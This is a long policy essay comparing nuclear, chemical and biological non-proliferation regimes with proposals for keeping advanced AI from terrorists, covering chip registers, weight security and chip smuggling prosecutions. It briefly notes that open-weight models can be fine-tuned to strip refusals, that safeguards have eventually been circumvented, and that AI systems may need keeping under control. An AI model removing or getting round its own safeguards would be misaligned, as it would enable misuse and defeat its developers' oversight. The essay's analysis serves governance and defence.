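# Resolution 1540, Nunn–Lugar and the Nuclear Security Summits as models for keeping AI from non-state actors

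## Background: terrorists, weapons materials and advanced AI

In arms control, a non-state actor is a person or body acting without the lawful authority of any state in the activity concerned. This definition comes from Resolution 1540, which the United Nations Security Council adopted in 2004. It applies regardless of motive, so it covers a supplier who wants money as well as a terrorist group with a cause, as Ahlström explains in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*. Since 1991 governments have built several regimes to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the materials for making them, away from such actors. This work is part of non-proliferation, the effort to stop a dangerous capability from spreading to those who do not yet have it. Since 2025 a number of writers have proposed these regimes as models for keeping advanced AI from the same actors.

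### How non-state actors became a separate problem

During the Cold War, non-proliferation mostly concerned states. The main treaties (the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972 and, just after the Cold War, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993) bind the governments that join them. Ahlström judges that their drafters mainly wanted to stop weapons spreading from one state to another. Only the chemical convention, which requires its members in some detail to pass criminal laws against individuals, might be suited to dealing with non-state actors.

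The Soviet Union, which had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, dissolved within months of a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991. *Nunn-Lugar 25th Anniversary Shows Cooperative Security Worked* (Blanton and Savranskaya, 2016) includes a CIA list that places 3,429 Soviet strategic warheads in republics outside Russia. Dick Cheney, then US defence secretary, said on television in December 1991 that if the Soviets kept control of 99 per cent of 25,000 to 30,000 weapons, as many as 250 could still get loose, but none did.

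It was harder to be sure that the material for making bombs was secure. The US embassy in Moscow reported in 1994 that the Soviet system had relied on secret-police control of society and on the isolation of its nuclear sites and specialists. It had little of the protection at each building that American sites used, so once the police state weakened, the material was poorly protected against theft. *Reducing the greatest risks of nuclear theft & terrorism* (Bunn, 2009) describes the Russian sites of the 1990s as having gaping holes in their fences and no detectors to raise an alarm if someone walked out with plutonium in a briefcase. Staff also had reason to be tempted, since Russia's atomic energy minister wrote to President Yeltsin in July 1993 that two nuclear weapons centres had not paid that month's salaries.

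Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic cult in Japan, was the kind of buyer that worried governments. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on five Tokyo subway trains. Olson's *Aum Shinrikyo* (1999) gives 12 dead and just under 3,800 injured; Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* gives 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured. The cult had already killed seven people with sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994, in an attack on three judges whom it expected to rule against it in a property dispute. It acted without government backing, but one of its leaders put its net worth at about $1.5 billion. It bought first-rate equipment over the counter for a plant that its engineers designed to make thousands of kilograms of sarin a year. It also bought land in Australia, intending to prospect for uranium.

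Ahlström holds that proliferation to non-state actors was not on the international agenda before the attacks of 11 September 2001. This is slightly overstated for Washington, where experts told Congress in 1996 that badly guarded Russian sites could supply terrorists. Congress responded by expanding its security programmes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2015). But the 2001 attacks spread the concern beyond Washington. Al Qaeda had shown that it wanted to kill on a large scale, and evidence soon emerged that it wanted nuclear weapons to do so. Two Pakistani nuclear weapons scientists had met Osama bin Laden shortly before the attacks. Documents from Afghanistan revealed a research effort that had reached preliminary tests with conventional explosives in the desert, and, according to Bunn, the group's operatives tried repeatedly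 to buy stolen nuclear material.

### Why fissile material is the hard step

Al Qaeda lacked fissile material, which means highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. A nuclear bomb requires one or the other, and neither can be mined. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that a bomb needs, and raising that share to a useful level takes hundreds or thousands of linked centrifuges. Plutonium is produced in a reactor, and a chemical plant must then separate it from intensely radioactive spent fuel. Bunn (2021) notes in *Uranium enrichment, proliferation, safeguards* that more than 90 per cent of the effort in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first bombs, went into producing material.

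No terrorist group can produce the material itself, but repeated government studies, in the United States and elsewhere, have concluded that a technically sophisticated group might be able to turn stolen material into a crude weapon. Whether terrorists can get a bomb therefore depends largely on whether states keep control of their stocks, and nearly all nuclear security policy follows from this. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) likewise says that a terrorist nuclear attack would require the complicity of a state, the failure of a state's controls or the failure of the state itself. Bunn thinks deliberate complicity is very unlikely, because investigators might trace the material and the supplier would face overwhelming retaliation, which leaves theft as the more likely route.

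*The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from the independent expert panel IPFM, estimates that the world held about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki used about 6 kilograms of plutonium, about one part in 95,000 of that plutonium stock. That much plutonium fits in a suitcase and gives off too little radiation for border guards to find it easily, so the best place to stop a theft is the building where the material is stored.

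Material accounting is therefore important. It means measuring and recording a stock so that a loss or theft can be detected. By 2009 the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects civil nuclear sites, had documented about 18 cases of theft or loss that the states concerned had confirmed. In virtually all the known cases, no one noticed anything missing until police or customs seized the material. Insiders committed or helped with every documented theft. These cases show that material can be lost or stolen without its owner knowing. They do not show that an attack is close, and the National Academies' committee does not foresee an imminent one.

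### Why chemical and biological weapons differ

Chemical and biological weapons require no rare material and can be cheap to develop. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Biological and chemical warfare overview extract from Global Catastrophic Risk report 2022* (2023) concludes that this puts them within reach of every state and of organised non-state actors. For chemical weapons, the historical record is broadly consistent with this. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) reviews incidents involving 47 countries, and many of the perpetrators used common or industrial chemicals. Governments cannot lock these chemicals up because ordinary industry depends on them.

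Biological weapons raise a further difficulty because they are alive or come from living things. Pathogens multiply inside a host, so an attacker needs only a small amount, which Rorotoko's *Living Weapons* (2009) treats as central to the problem. Their ability to multiply also makes pathogens harder to account for than plutonium. A guard who weighs plutonium each month can tell whether some is missing, but weighing a freezer of cultures would reveal very little, because a thief could take a trace and grow more.

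Biological attacks are very rare. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* cites an estimate that they make up 0.02 per cent of all terrorist attacks in history. Aum Shinrikyo is the most instructive failure, since the cult had money, premises, scientists and several years. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, draws on interviews that former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig and a team of researchers held with cult members, some of them on death row. The cult made perhaps 450 tonnes of liquid meant to contain botulinum toxin and sprayed it around Tokyo from trucks, but it harmed nobody. The cult's anthrax turned out to be a harmless vaccine strain. The man in charge had studied virology and lacked practical experience with bacteria. At the launch of the team's report, Danzig said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe (Global Security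 Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

It is unclear how far Aum's failure generalises to other groups. Bleek blames the cult's ineptitude about as much as the inherent difficulty of the task, and warns that a later group might be less inept. The one successful attack with a highly dangerous pathogen also suggests that expertise matters. In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* records that investigators later concluded the sender was a US biological weapons researcher who had stolen the sample from his own laboratory, and who would therefore already have had the skill. Expertise seems to be the scarce requirement for biological weapons, rather than material as with nuclear weapons.

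### Five regimes in twenty-five years

Governments answered these problems piecemeal, usually after a fright.

The Nunn–Lugar programme, the oldest of the regimes, is named after Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, the two US senators who proposed it. In November 1991 Congress allowed the Defense Department to spend up to $400 million on helping the Soviet Union and its successors destroy, transport and safeguard their weapons. This kind of work is called threat reduction, which means helping another country, including with money, to secure or destroy its weapons, materials and expertise. The Congressional Research Service reports that the work in Russia had nearly stopped by 2015, while similar projects continued elsewhere.

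In 2002 the Group of Eight, leading industrial powers that then included Russia, set up the Global Partnership so that more countries would share the cost. European and other governments used it to pay for projects in Russia.

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to peace. Decisions under Chapter VII bind every member state, and this one requires them all to have laws and controls that keep these weapons from non-state actors. The Stimson Center (2024) traces the resolution to the 2001 attacks and the exposure of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's private trade in nuclear technology. A Council body, the 1540 Committee, monitors how states implement it.

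States adopted two treaty texts in 2005. The International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism requires its parties to make such acts a crime and either to prosecute suspects found on their territory or to extradite them to a state that will. An amendment to the older Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material extended that treaty's duties to material in domestic use and storage.

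In April 2009, President Obama announced an effort to secure all the world's vulnerable nuclear material within four years. The Nuclear Security Summits brought heads of government together every two years from 2010 to 2016 to make pledges towards that goal. Some willing states also made joint pledges, which diplomats called "gift baskets". Bunn observed in 2021 that progress had slowed since the summits ended and that few leaders had paid the subject much attention.

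### Chips, weights and open-weight models

The kind of AI model that answers questions and writes software is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, which start out random. During training, a computer feeds the model a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and adjusts each number slightly to reduce that error. The computer repeats this over trillions of words. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on tasks that a machine can mark, such as programming problems.

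Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. AI chips are specialised processors that do many of these multiplications at once. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips or more, wired together in data centres that draw as much power as a town. Running a copy of the finished model takes far fewer chips.

Training produces a file containing the final values of all those numbers, which are called the model weights. A copy of the file works as well as the original, and anyone who has one can run or alter the model without repeating the training. Although the file is expensive to produce, it is small. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a pocket diary.

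Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet, so the company can refuse a request, keep records or close an account. Others release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone may download. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies. A user with suitable chips can run the model in private and train it a little more, for instance to remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

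### What governments fear

Some of the concern is that AI helps terrorists do more of what they already do. When the Security Council met on 11 September 2026 to mark 25 years since the attacks on New York and Washington, UN News expected the briefers to focus on militants' use of AI, drones and encrypted platforms to recruit and to plan attacks. Members were ready to adopt the Council's first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. The talks had reportedly been tense, with members disagreeing over the wording on new technology, among other points, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), which carried the UN report.

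The graver fear is that AI will give terrorists expert help with pathogens. If Aum Shinrikyo failed because it lacked expertise, a system that gives expert answers to anyone who asks might remove the obstacle that has kept biological attacks so rare. Unlike a textbook, a model can respond to a confused reader. How much this matters depends on what kind of knowledge was missing. Written advice does not give anyone practical laboratory skill, and Bleek argues that although Aum's bacteria were what stopped it, better bacteria would still have left the cult with poor production and dispersal methods. Help with a single step would probably not have been enough. Governments worry about help with every step, and Aum's history cannot settle whether that would have been enough, because the cult had nothing like it.

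The other large fear is automated hacking, for which direct evidence emerged in 2026. Breaking into a well-defended computer system has long required scarce and expensive experts, most of the best of whom work for states or security firms. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic declined to put its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It instead gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software before attackers had anything comparable. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, though the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

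The head start was short, because on 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with added safeguards (announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*). Governments that want to keep such abilities from criminals and terrorists may therefore have months to act, whereas those guarding plutonium have had decades.

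## The argument for treating AI like weapons material

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that governments should guard advanced AI much as they guard the materials for nuclear weapons. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

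1. Governments cannot rely on threats to restrain terrorists, so they must limit what terrorists are able to do.
2. Dangerous AI depends on inputs, chiefly chips and model weights, that governments and companies can control.
3. Rival powers share an interest in keeping those inputs from terrorists, even while they compete with each other.
4. Controls on weapons materials have helped to make catastrophic attacks rare.
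5. Governments should therefore build similar controls for AI.

Someone could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion because they think defending against attacks is easier than denying attackers their tools. Hendrycks and colleagues respond that attackers have the advantage in areas such as biology and critical infrastructure. An engineered pathogen spreads by itself while researchers are still looking for a cure. Flaws in the software that runs power and water systems can go unrepaired for years or decades, because the plant cannot stop running or the software's maker has gone out of business. Where a technology favours defenders, Hendrycks and colleagues would let it spread freely. Most of their disagreement with critics is about how often AI favours defenders.

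The premise that non-state actors cannot be deterred is easy to overstate. The National Academies' committee thinks that near-certain attribution and retaliation may deter some of them, while others, such as ISIS, court retaliation because they want a wider war. Christopher McIntosh and Ian Storey argued in 2019 that a group with a nuclear weapon might use it for blackmail or keep it secret, and that governments could still deter the group from detonating it, according to Global Security Review. But the argument still holds if threats would fail to stop even one capable group. Deterrence may also be weaker for AI than for bombs, since AI-assisted cyberattacks may be hard to trace and attackers who expect to stay unknown have little reason to fear retaliation.

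### Three kinds of security

Compute security means knowing where advanced chips are and stopping smugglers from moving them. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", with licences, inspections and chips that can report their location. They point to a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power used to build a model and its scores on standard tests. But a terrorist group only needs to run a model, not build one, and running one takes far fewer chips. The weights may therefore matter more than the chips for keeping AI from terrorists. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a related caution from Sastry and colleagues that the release of trained weights has no exact nuclear equivalent and could undermine controls on hardware.

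Information security protects the weights and the research ideas behind them. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to be able to withstand well-funded terrorist groups and insiders who would leak a model on principle. They do not ask for protection against the best intelligence services. Such protection could take years and would drive away foreign talent, since Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most American AI companies. They think public release may be far more dangerous than theft by a rival superpower, because it puts the model in the hands of terrorists. This assumes the rival would secure what it stole. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) offers some support for that assumption, saying that states that have extracted secrets could set up their own security against further spread.

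Hendrycks and colleagues also propose an international red line against releasing the weights of any model with the abilities of an expert virologist. Anyone who downloaded such a model could train it further on virology papers.

It is hard to say when a model has crossed this line. They report that by early 2025 some leading systems without safeguards already outscored experts on numerous virology tests. In their appendix, they suggest a more informative measure: testing whether amateurs in a closed setting can make a powerful weapon. Such a trial could detect the practical skill that Aum Shinrikyo lacked and that a written test may miss. They choose the Biological Weapons Convention as the precedent for the red line, which is odd because their own comparison of past regimes lists it under "low control". They say they consistently prefer the middle option, which in that comparison means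 the inspectorates for nuclear and chemical weapons.

Hendrycks and colleagues use "AI security" to cover the models that companies keep on their own servers and offer to the public, as well as work on keeping AI systems themselves under control. Developers train a model to refuse requests that would help terrorists, filter its inputs and outputs, and check who their customers are, so that a working virologist can get help that an anonymous account cannot. Some systems resisted tens of thousands of attempts before anyone got round their safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues expect each layer to miss some attempts and rely on the others to catch them. They would make developers partly liable for catastrophic misuse rather than require licences, because good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up.

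Hendrycks and colleagues also propose that rival states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects to deter a rush for dominance. Rogue regimes and extremists might not respond to such threats, so controls on chip smuggling complement deterrence by keeping large stocks of chips from them.

### Nunn–Lugar as a precedent for China

The United States paid to secure Russian uranium because stolen material could have threatened Americans. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the United States could urge China to safeguard its AI chips for the same reason, and that China may be more willing if the United States first treats its own chips like fissile material. Whether the two governments share enough of an interest is disputed.

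The precedent is a better match for the danger than for the remedy. American money mattered in the 1990s because Russia was not paying its nuclear workers, and China has no such need. The United States was also not trying to keep uranium out of Russian hands. But Hendrycks and colleagues' example of the smuggling they want to stop is a facility in Singapore that diverts chips to China, so they would be asking China to help guard chips that the United States is trying to deny it.

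### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that governments should reject non-proliferation for AI and build resilience instead, meaning a society's capacity to deal with harm when it occurs. One of their reasons is that a model often lacks the context to distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one. A fraudster may ask for a persuasive email that would pass as ordinary marketing, without mentioning the rest of the plan. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work whether a person or an AI wrote the message. They would place defences against biological weapons at the point where an attacker has to obtain materials and equipment.

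They also expect denial to fail because many organisations have published their code, data and methods, training keeps getting cheaper, and criminals can ignore licensing rules. A country that had relied on keeping models scarce would be badly prepared if someone leaked the weights. Scarcity would also make many products depend on the same few models and share their flaws, much as the widespread use of Microsoft Windows helped computer worms spread in the 2000s.

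In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, and that non-proliferation can delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most. They still accept export controls on chips as a modest measure, and say that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run.

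That concession narrows the dispute to how much to rely on a head start of a few months, which both sides would accept. In computer security, those months help only if someone uses them to repair software, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Their argument is harder to make in biology, because restricting dangerous materials and equipment is itself a kind of non-proliferation, applied at a later stage, and pathogens are harder to account for than plutonium. They also admit that governments have a poor record on resilience, which needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies by order.

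### A draft agreement that would bind states too

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) doubt that resilience would be enough. They argue that even if defenders eventually harden every critical computer system, AI will probably be able to attack some of them before then, and that biological weapons may permanently favour the attacker.

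Their main fear, though, is superintelligence, which the draft treaty defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. If its makers could not control such a system, it would hardly matter whether they were terrorists or a government. So the draft, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, restricts AI development by its own member states and aims its non-proliferation measures mainly at states that stay outside.

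The United States and China would lead the coalition. Members would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times that many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

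Limits on computing power become less effective as training methods improve. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three every year. At that rate, the same chips could do the equivalent job in eight months if they started a year later. After a little over four years, a run that once needed 10²⁴ operations would need only 10²² and would not be monitored at all. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers possible limits, such as a cap of 5 per cent on the share of computer code in a model's training data.

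This arithmetic is also a problem for Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal to keep research ideas from spreading while letting the research continue. Aum Shinrikyo could have bought sixteen H100s many times over with its claimed $1.5 billion.

They reject a halt because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid, and because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist, and suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency measures. Their treaty would demand a great deal if its only purpose were to prevent terrorism. Its advantage is that terrorists cannot steal or download a model that nobody has made. The nuclear equivalent is removing all highly enriched uranium from a country instead of guarding it better.

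### Did the old controls work?

Hendrycks and colleagues say that export controls have helped to make catastrophes with these weapons rare. They describe how the controls operate but give no evidence that they stopped anyone, and their leading example of terrorism is Aum Shinrikyo, which made sarin despite the controls. The National Academies' committee likewise writes that "it is no accident" that the world has escaped a nuclear attack since 1945. But we would expect to see no nuclear terrorism if controls worked, if a bomb was too difficult for any terrorist group to build, or if hardly any group tried.

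In 2004 Graham Allison of Harvard judged that terrorists were more likely than not to explode a nuclear bomb somewhere within ten years, and he bet colleagues $51 to $49 that they would. He lost the bet but stood by the estimate in *Did We Beat the Odds or Change Them?* (2018), arguing that a single toss is very little evidence about whether a coin is weighted 51 to 49. He
made the same forecast for the decade ending in 2024, which also passed without an attack.

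Two decades without a nuclear terrorist attack are more informative than Allison allowed. If the risk had been 51 per cent in each decade, the chance of avoiding an attack in both would have been 0.49 × 0.49, or about 24 per cent. If it had been 5 per cent, the chance would have been about 90 per cent. The record therefore favours the lower figure by nearly four to one, but it doesn't explain why the risk was low. Allison's 2004 forecast assumed no significant new precautions, and governments then took thousands, so he may have been right about the danger even though no attack occurred.

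Comparing different kinds of attack is more informative than counting years without an attack. Allison points out that no terrorist attack in the United States killed more than 100 people in the sixteen years after September 2001, although guns, trucks and crowds were easy to find. Controls on nuclear material cannot explain that. The absence of attacks with dirty bombs, which use ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material, is similar. The material for them is easier to get, and Arms Control Wonk (2012), a specialist blog, noted that a lack of skill does not explain their absence very well. Both comparisons suggest that few groups were willing and able to mount any large attack, perhaps because the campaign against al-Qaeda killed or captured so many of its leaders. Dirty bombs are an imperfect test, however, since a group that wanted mass deaths might not bother with a weapon that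 kills few people.

Al-Qaeda tried to buy highly enriched uranium in Africa, Europe and Russia in the mid-1990s, but every attempt failed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Terrorists Nuclear Capabilities*. So material was an obstacle for at least one determined group. Yet Russian sites were badly guarded at the time, so it seems that thieves and buyers had trouble finding each other.

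Bunn and Wier, in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*, call building a nuclear bomb one of the hardest missions terrorists could attempt, though not an impossible one. Sceptics reply that a plot has to succeed at many steps in a row. A group with a four-in-five chance at each of ten steps would complete them all about one time in nine. The Cato Institute's *Nuclear Alarmism* describes the terrorist bomb as a fear that alarmists took up when the Cold War ended.

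Better evidence could come from captured documents and interviews with plotters, which might show whether they gave up because they lacked material, skill or interest. Records of thefts before and after sites improved their security would also help. If thefts fell while the number of would-be buyers stayed the same, the drop could be attributed to the controls.

Each explanation has a different implication for AI. If securing weapons material prevented attacks, a similar approach to AI needs something that can be secured, and unreleased model weights are the closest candidate. If terrorists mostly lacked skill, the past record offers little reassurance, because an AI model might supply that skill. Allison warned that the situation could change overnight if terrorists became less technically inept. If few groups ever wanted such weapons, controls on AI would prevent few attacks, unless easier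 methods tempted people who could never have organised a bomb plot.

Researchers can test some of this. Trials would show how much skill a model adds to an amateur's own, and comparing misuse of open-weight models with misuse of equally capable closed ones would show whether restricting access makes a difference. Narayanan and Kapoor complain of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers actually use AI.

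## Can AI chips be guarded like fissile material?

States guard fissile material in two ways. Physical protection prevents theft with vaults, fences, armed guards, detectors at the exits and rules against anyone being alone with the material. Material accounting shows whether that protection has failed. At regular intervals, staff at a nuclear site take the amount recorded at the last count, add what has arrived, subtract what has left, and compare the result with what they measure. A shortfall means either an error or missing material.

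Small shortfalls are normal because nobody can exactly measure a liquid or powder flowing through a chemical plant. To decide which ones matter, the International Atomic Energy Agency uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a first bomb. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The plutonium figure is higher than the 6 kg in the Nagasaki bomb because it allows for losses in manufacture. A plant that separated 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1 per cent could be wrong by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so it needs seals, cameras and guards as well as accurate measurement.

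The Agency's inspectors use these figures to check that governments are not turning civil material into weapons. Each government is responsible for stopping thieves on its own territory.

### How chips compare

Hendrycks and colleagues liken making AI chips to enriching uranium, since both need complex processes that few organisations have mastered. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all of those. A government that wanted to count the chips could therefore start its records at a handful of factories.

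Chips are also easier to count than plutonium. They are separate items with serial numbers, so a count can show that even one is missing from a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a register of chips. Sellers would apply for a licence that names the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Firms with a good record could skip the licence if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would compare the register with what they found on site, helped by cameras that reveal tampering. They would also monitor the disposal of worn-out chips, so that nobody could report a working chip as scrapped and then sell it.

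The other differences make chips harder to control. Hardly anyone outside government has a use for highly enriched uranium, so an unexpected order for it is suspicious in itself. Companies have sold millions of AI chips, and ordinary businesses use them for advertising, drug research and customer service, so a seller has no reason to suspect an order for one more server.

Chips also go out of date, whereas plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years. This helps a new register, because the chips it missed will matter less for training leading models after a few years. Aging does less to limit their use for running models, because old chips still work and, as methods improve, can run more capable models than they could when new.

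Another difference is that people can use chips remotely. A customer in one country can rent chips in another and send them work over the internet, so even a perfect record of every chip's location would not show who is using them.

In one respect an AI chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it is used to make the dangerous thing, a model's weights, and can then be used to make more. But anyone who has the weights still needs some chips to run them.

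### Eight chips or tens of thousands

Suppose a group has a model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, or 1,000 gigabytes. To run at a useful speed, the model has to fit in the chips' own fast memory. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of it, so the group needs eight, which manufacturers sell together as a single server. Together they hold 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves 128 for the text the model is working on. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give for the slightly older H100, eight chips cost about $250,000. The group would need only four H200s if it stored each weight in half a byte, with some loss of quality.

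Training such a model might take 20,000 chips, 2,500 times as many as running one copy. Chip controls therefore limit who can train a leading model far more than who can run a stolen or downloaded one. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty allows sixteen H100s, and the eight-H200 server in this example would use only half of that allowance, since an H200 calculates about as fast as an H100 and mainly adds memory.

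It would also be hard to find by other means, because one server draws only around 10 kilowatts, about as much as four or five electric kettles. Hendrycks and colleagues say that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres, which may be true of sites with tens of thousands of chips.

A group that wanted thousands of copies of a model looking for software flaws at the same time would need many more chips than one server holds, and would be easier to notice. But a group that wanted advice on growing a pathogen would need only one copy.

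The "significant quantity" of chips therefore depends on what a government fears. It can lose track of a few hundred chips without much harm if its concern is a rival training a leading model, but the significant quantity is eight if it fears that terrorists will run a copied model. Eight chips out of, say, four million is one part in 500,000, whereas eight kilograms of the world's 570 tonnes of plutonium is one part in about 71,000. Chips are also on general sale, unlike plutonium.

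Chip controls may still help against terrorists indirectly. If only a few companies can train leading models, there are only a few sets of weights to protect.

### What the smugglers did

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China, but smugglers have found ways round the restrictions. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes five federal prosecutions with 14 defendants. Faisal's *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (2026) reports that four of the cases involve about $974 million of chips and servers. The same steps recur in these four cases: a front company buys the hardware legally, the paperwork names a buyer who never takes delivery, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends the goods on to China.

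Prosecutors allege that one front was a Florida property company that had never completed a property deal. They also allege that at a Houston warehouse, Nvidia's markings were replaced with the label of a nonexistent brand. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced charges against the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles.

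The fifth case is the largest. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that in March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, over servers worth at least $2.5 billion. The company's compliance team had recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China and that the inspectors saw non-working dummies. According to EconoTimes, the indictment also describes a recording from December 2025 in which a Taiwanese broker and others use a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers the day before a US Commerce Department inspection. The broker pleaded guilty in November 2026. A co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant is at large.

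If the allegations are true, the accounting failed because inspectors counted boxes and read labels without checking what was inside. Nuclear inspectors can detect the same trick by measuring radiation from a sealed container, since an empty one gives off none. Chip inspectors need an equivalent test, such as switching on the server and having each chip prove its identity with a secret key that a dummy would lack.

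The five cases involved about $3.5 billion of hardware, enough to buy about 110,000 H100 chips at roughly $31,000 each. The true number of chips must be lower, because newer chips cost more and part of the money paid for the rest of each server, but it is still on the scale needed to train a leading model. These are only the shipments that investigators found. *Tracking AI Chips*, published by Georgetown University's CSET in September 2026, says it is indisputable that chips are reaching countries that should not have them, but that nobody knows the exact volume.

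### Locating a chip by timing its replies

Several American proposals would have each chip show where it is. CSET compared the available methods, including video inspections and having owners mail in chips for checking, and preferred one based on timing. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay gives its maximum possible distance from the landmark.

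A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives 2 milliseconds after the landmark sent the number, the signal travelled at most 400 km there and back, so the chip is within 200 km. It is probably much closer, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delays. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a landmark in Singapore, however good its connection.

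Smugglers cannot beat this test by leaving a relay in Singapore that forwards the number to a chip in China, because the detour delays the reply. But a slow reply may come from a chip in Shenzhen or from a chip next door on a congested network, so the test can confirm that a chip is where it should be but cannot find one that has gone missing. Hendrycks and colleagues put the accuracy at tens to hundreds of kilometres, which they consider enough to tell whether a chip is in the right country. It may not be enough near a border, such as in Hanoi, which is less than 200 km from China.

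Nvidia already has a tool of this general kind. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. A year later it said that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use the software to verify the identity and location of its products. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, will be able to audit the results, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

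A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would make such checks a legal requirement. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a security mechanism on every advanced chip exported. Options include timing checks and "periodic on-site audits". Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that periodic visits need not be random or unannounced, so the owner can move things before the inspectors arrive. The hair-dryer episode supports the objection, since the people with the stickers apparently knew when to expect the inspection.

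Rehman also criticises the deadlines. The first draft, from May 2025, allowed 180 days for the basic mechanism. Under the later text, the department has two years to assess stronger mechanisms and two more to require them, so the requirement might come four years after the Act. Keeping a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it would be optional, although Hendrycks and colleagues treat such a record as the foundation.

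The Act was close to passing in early December 2026. House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the bills on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). One of the other two, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The United States still allows some H200s, the chips in the example above, into China case by case (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

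### Renting instead of buying

A company that cannot import chips can rent them in another country. Chinese companies have used data centres in places such as Malaysia and Thailand to train their models, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

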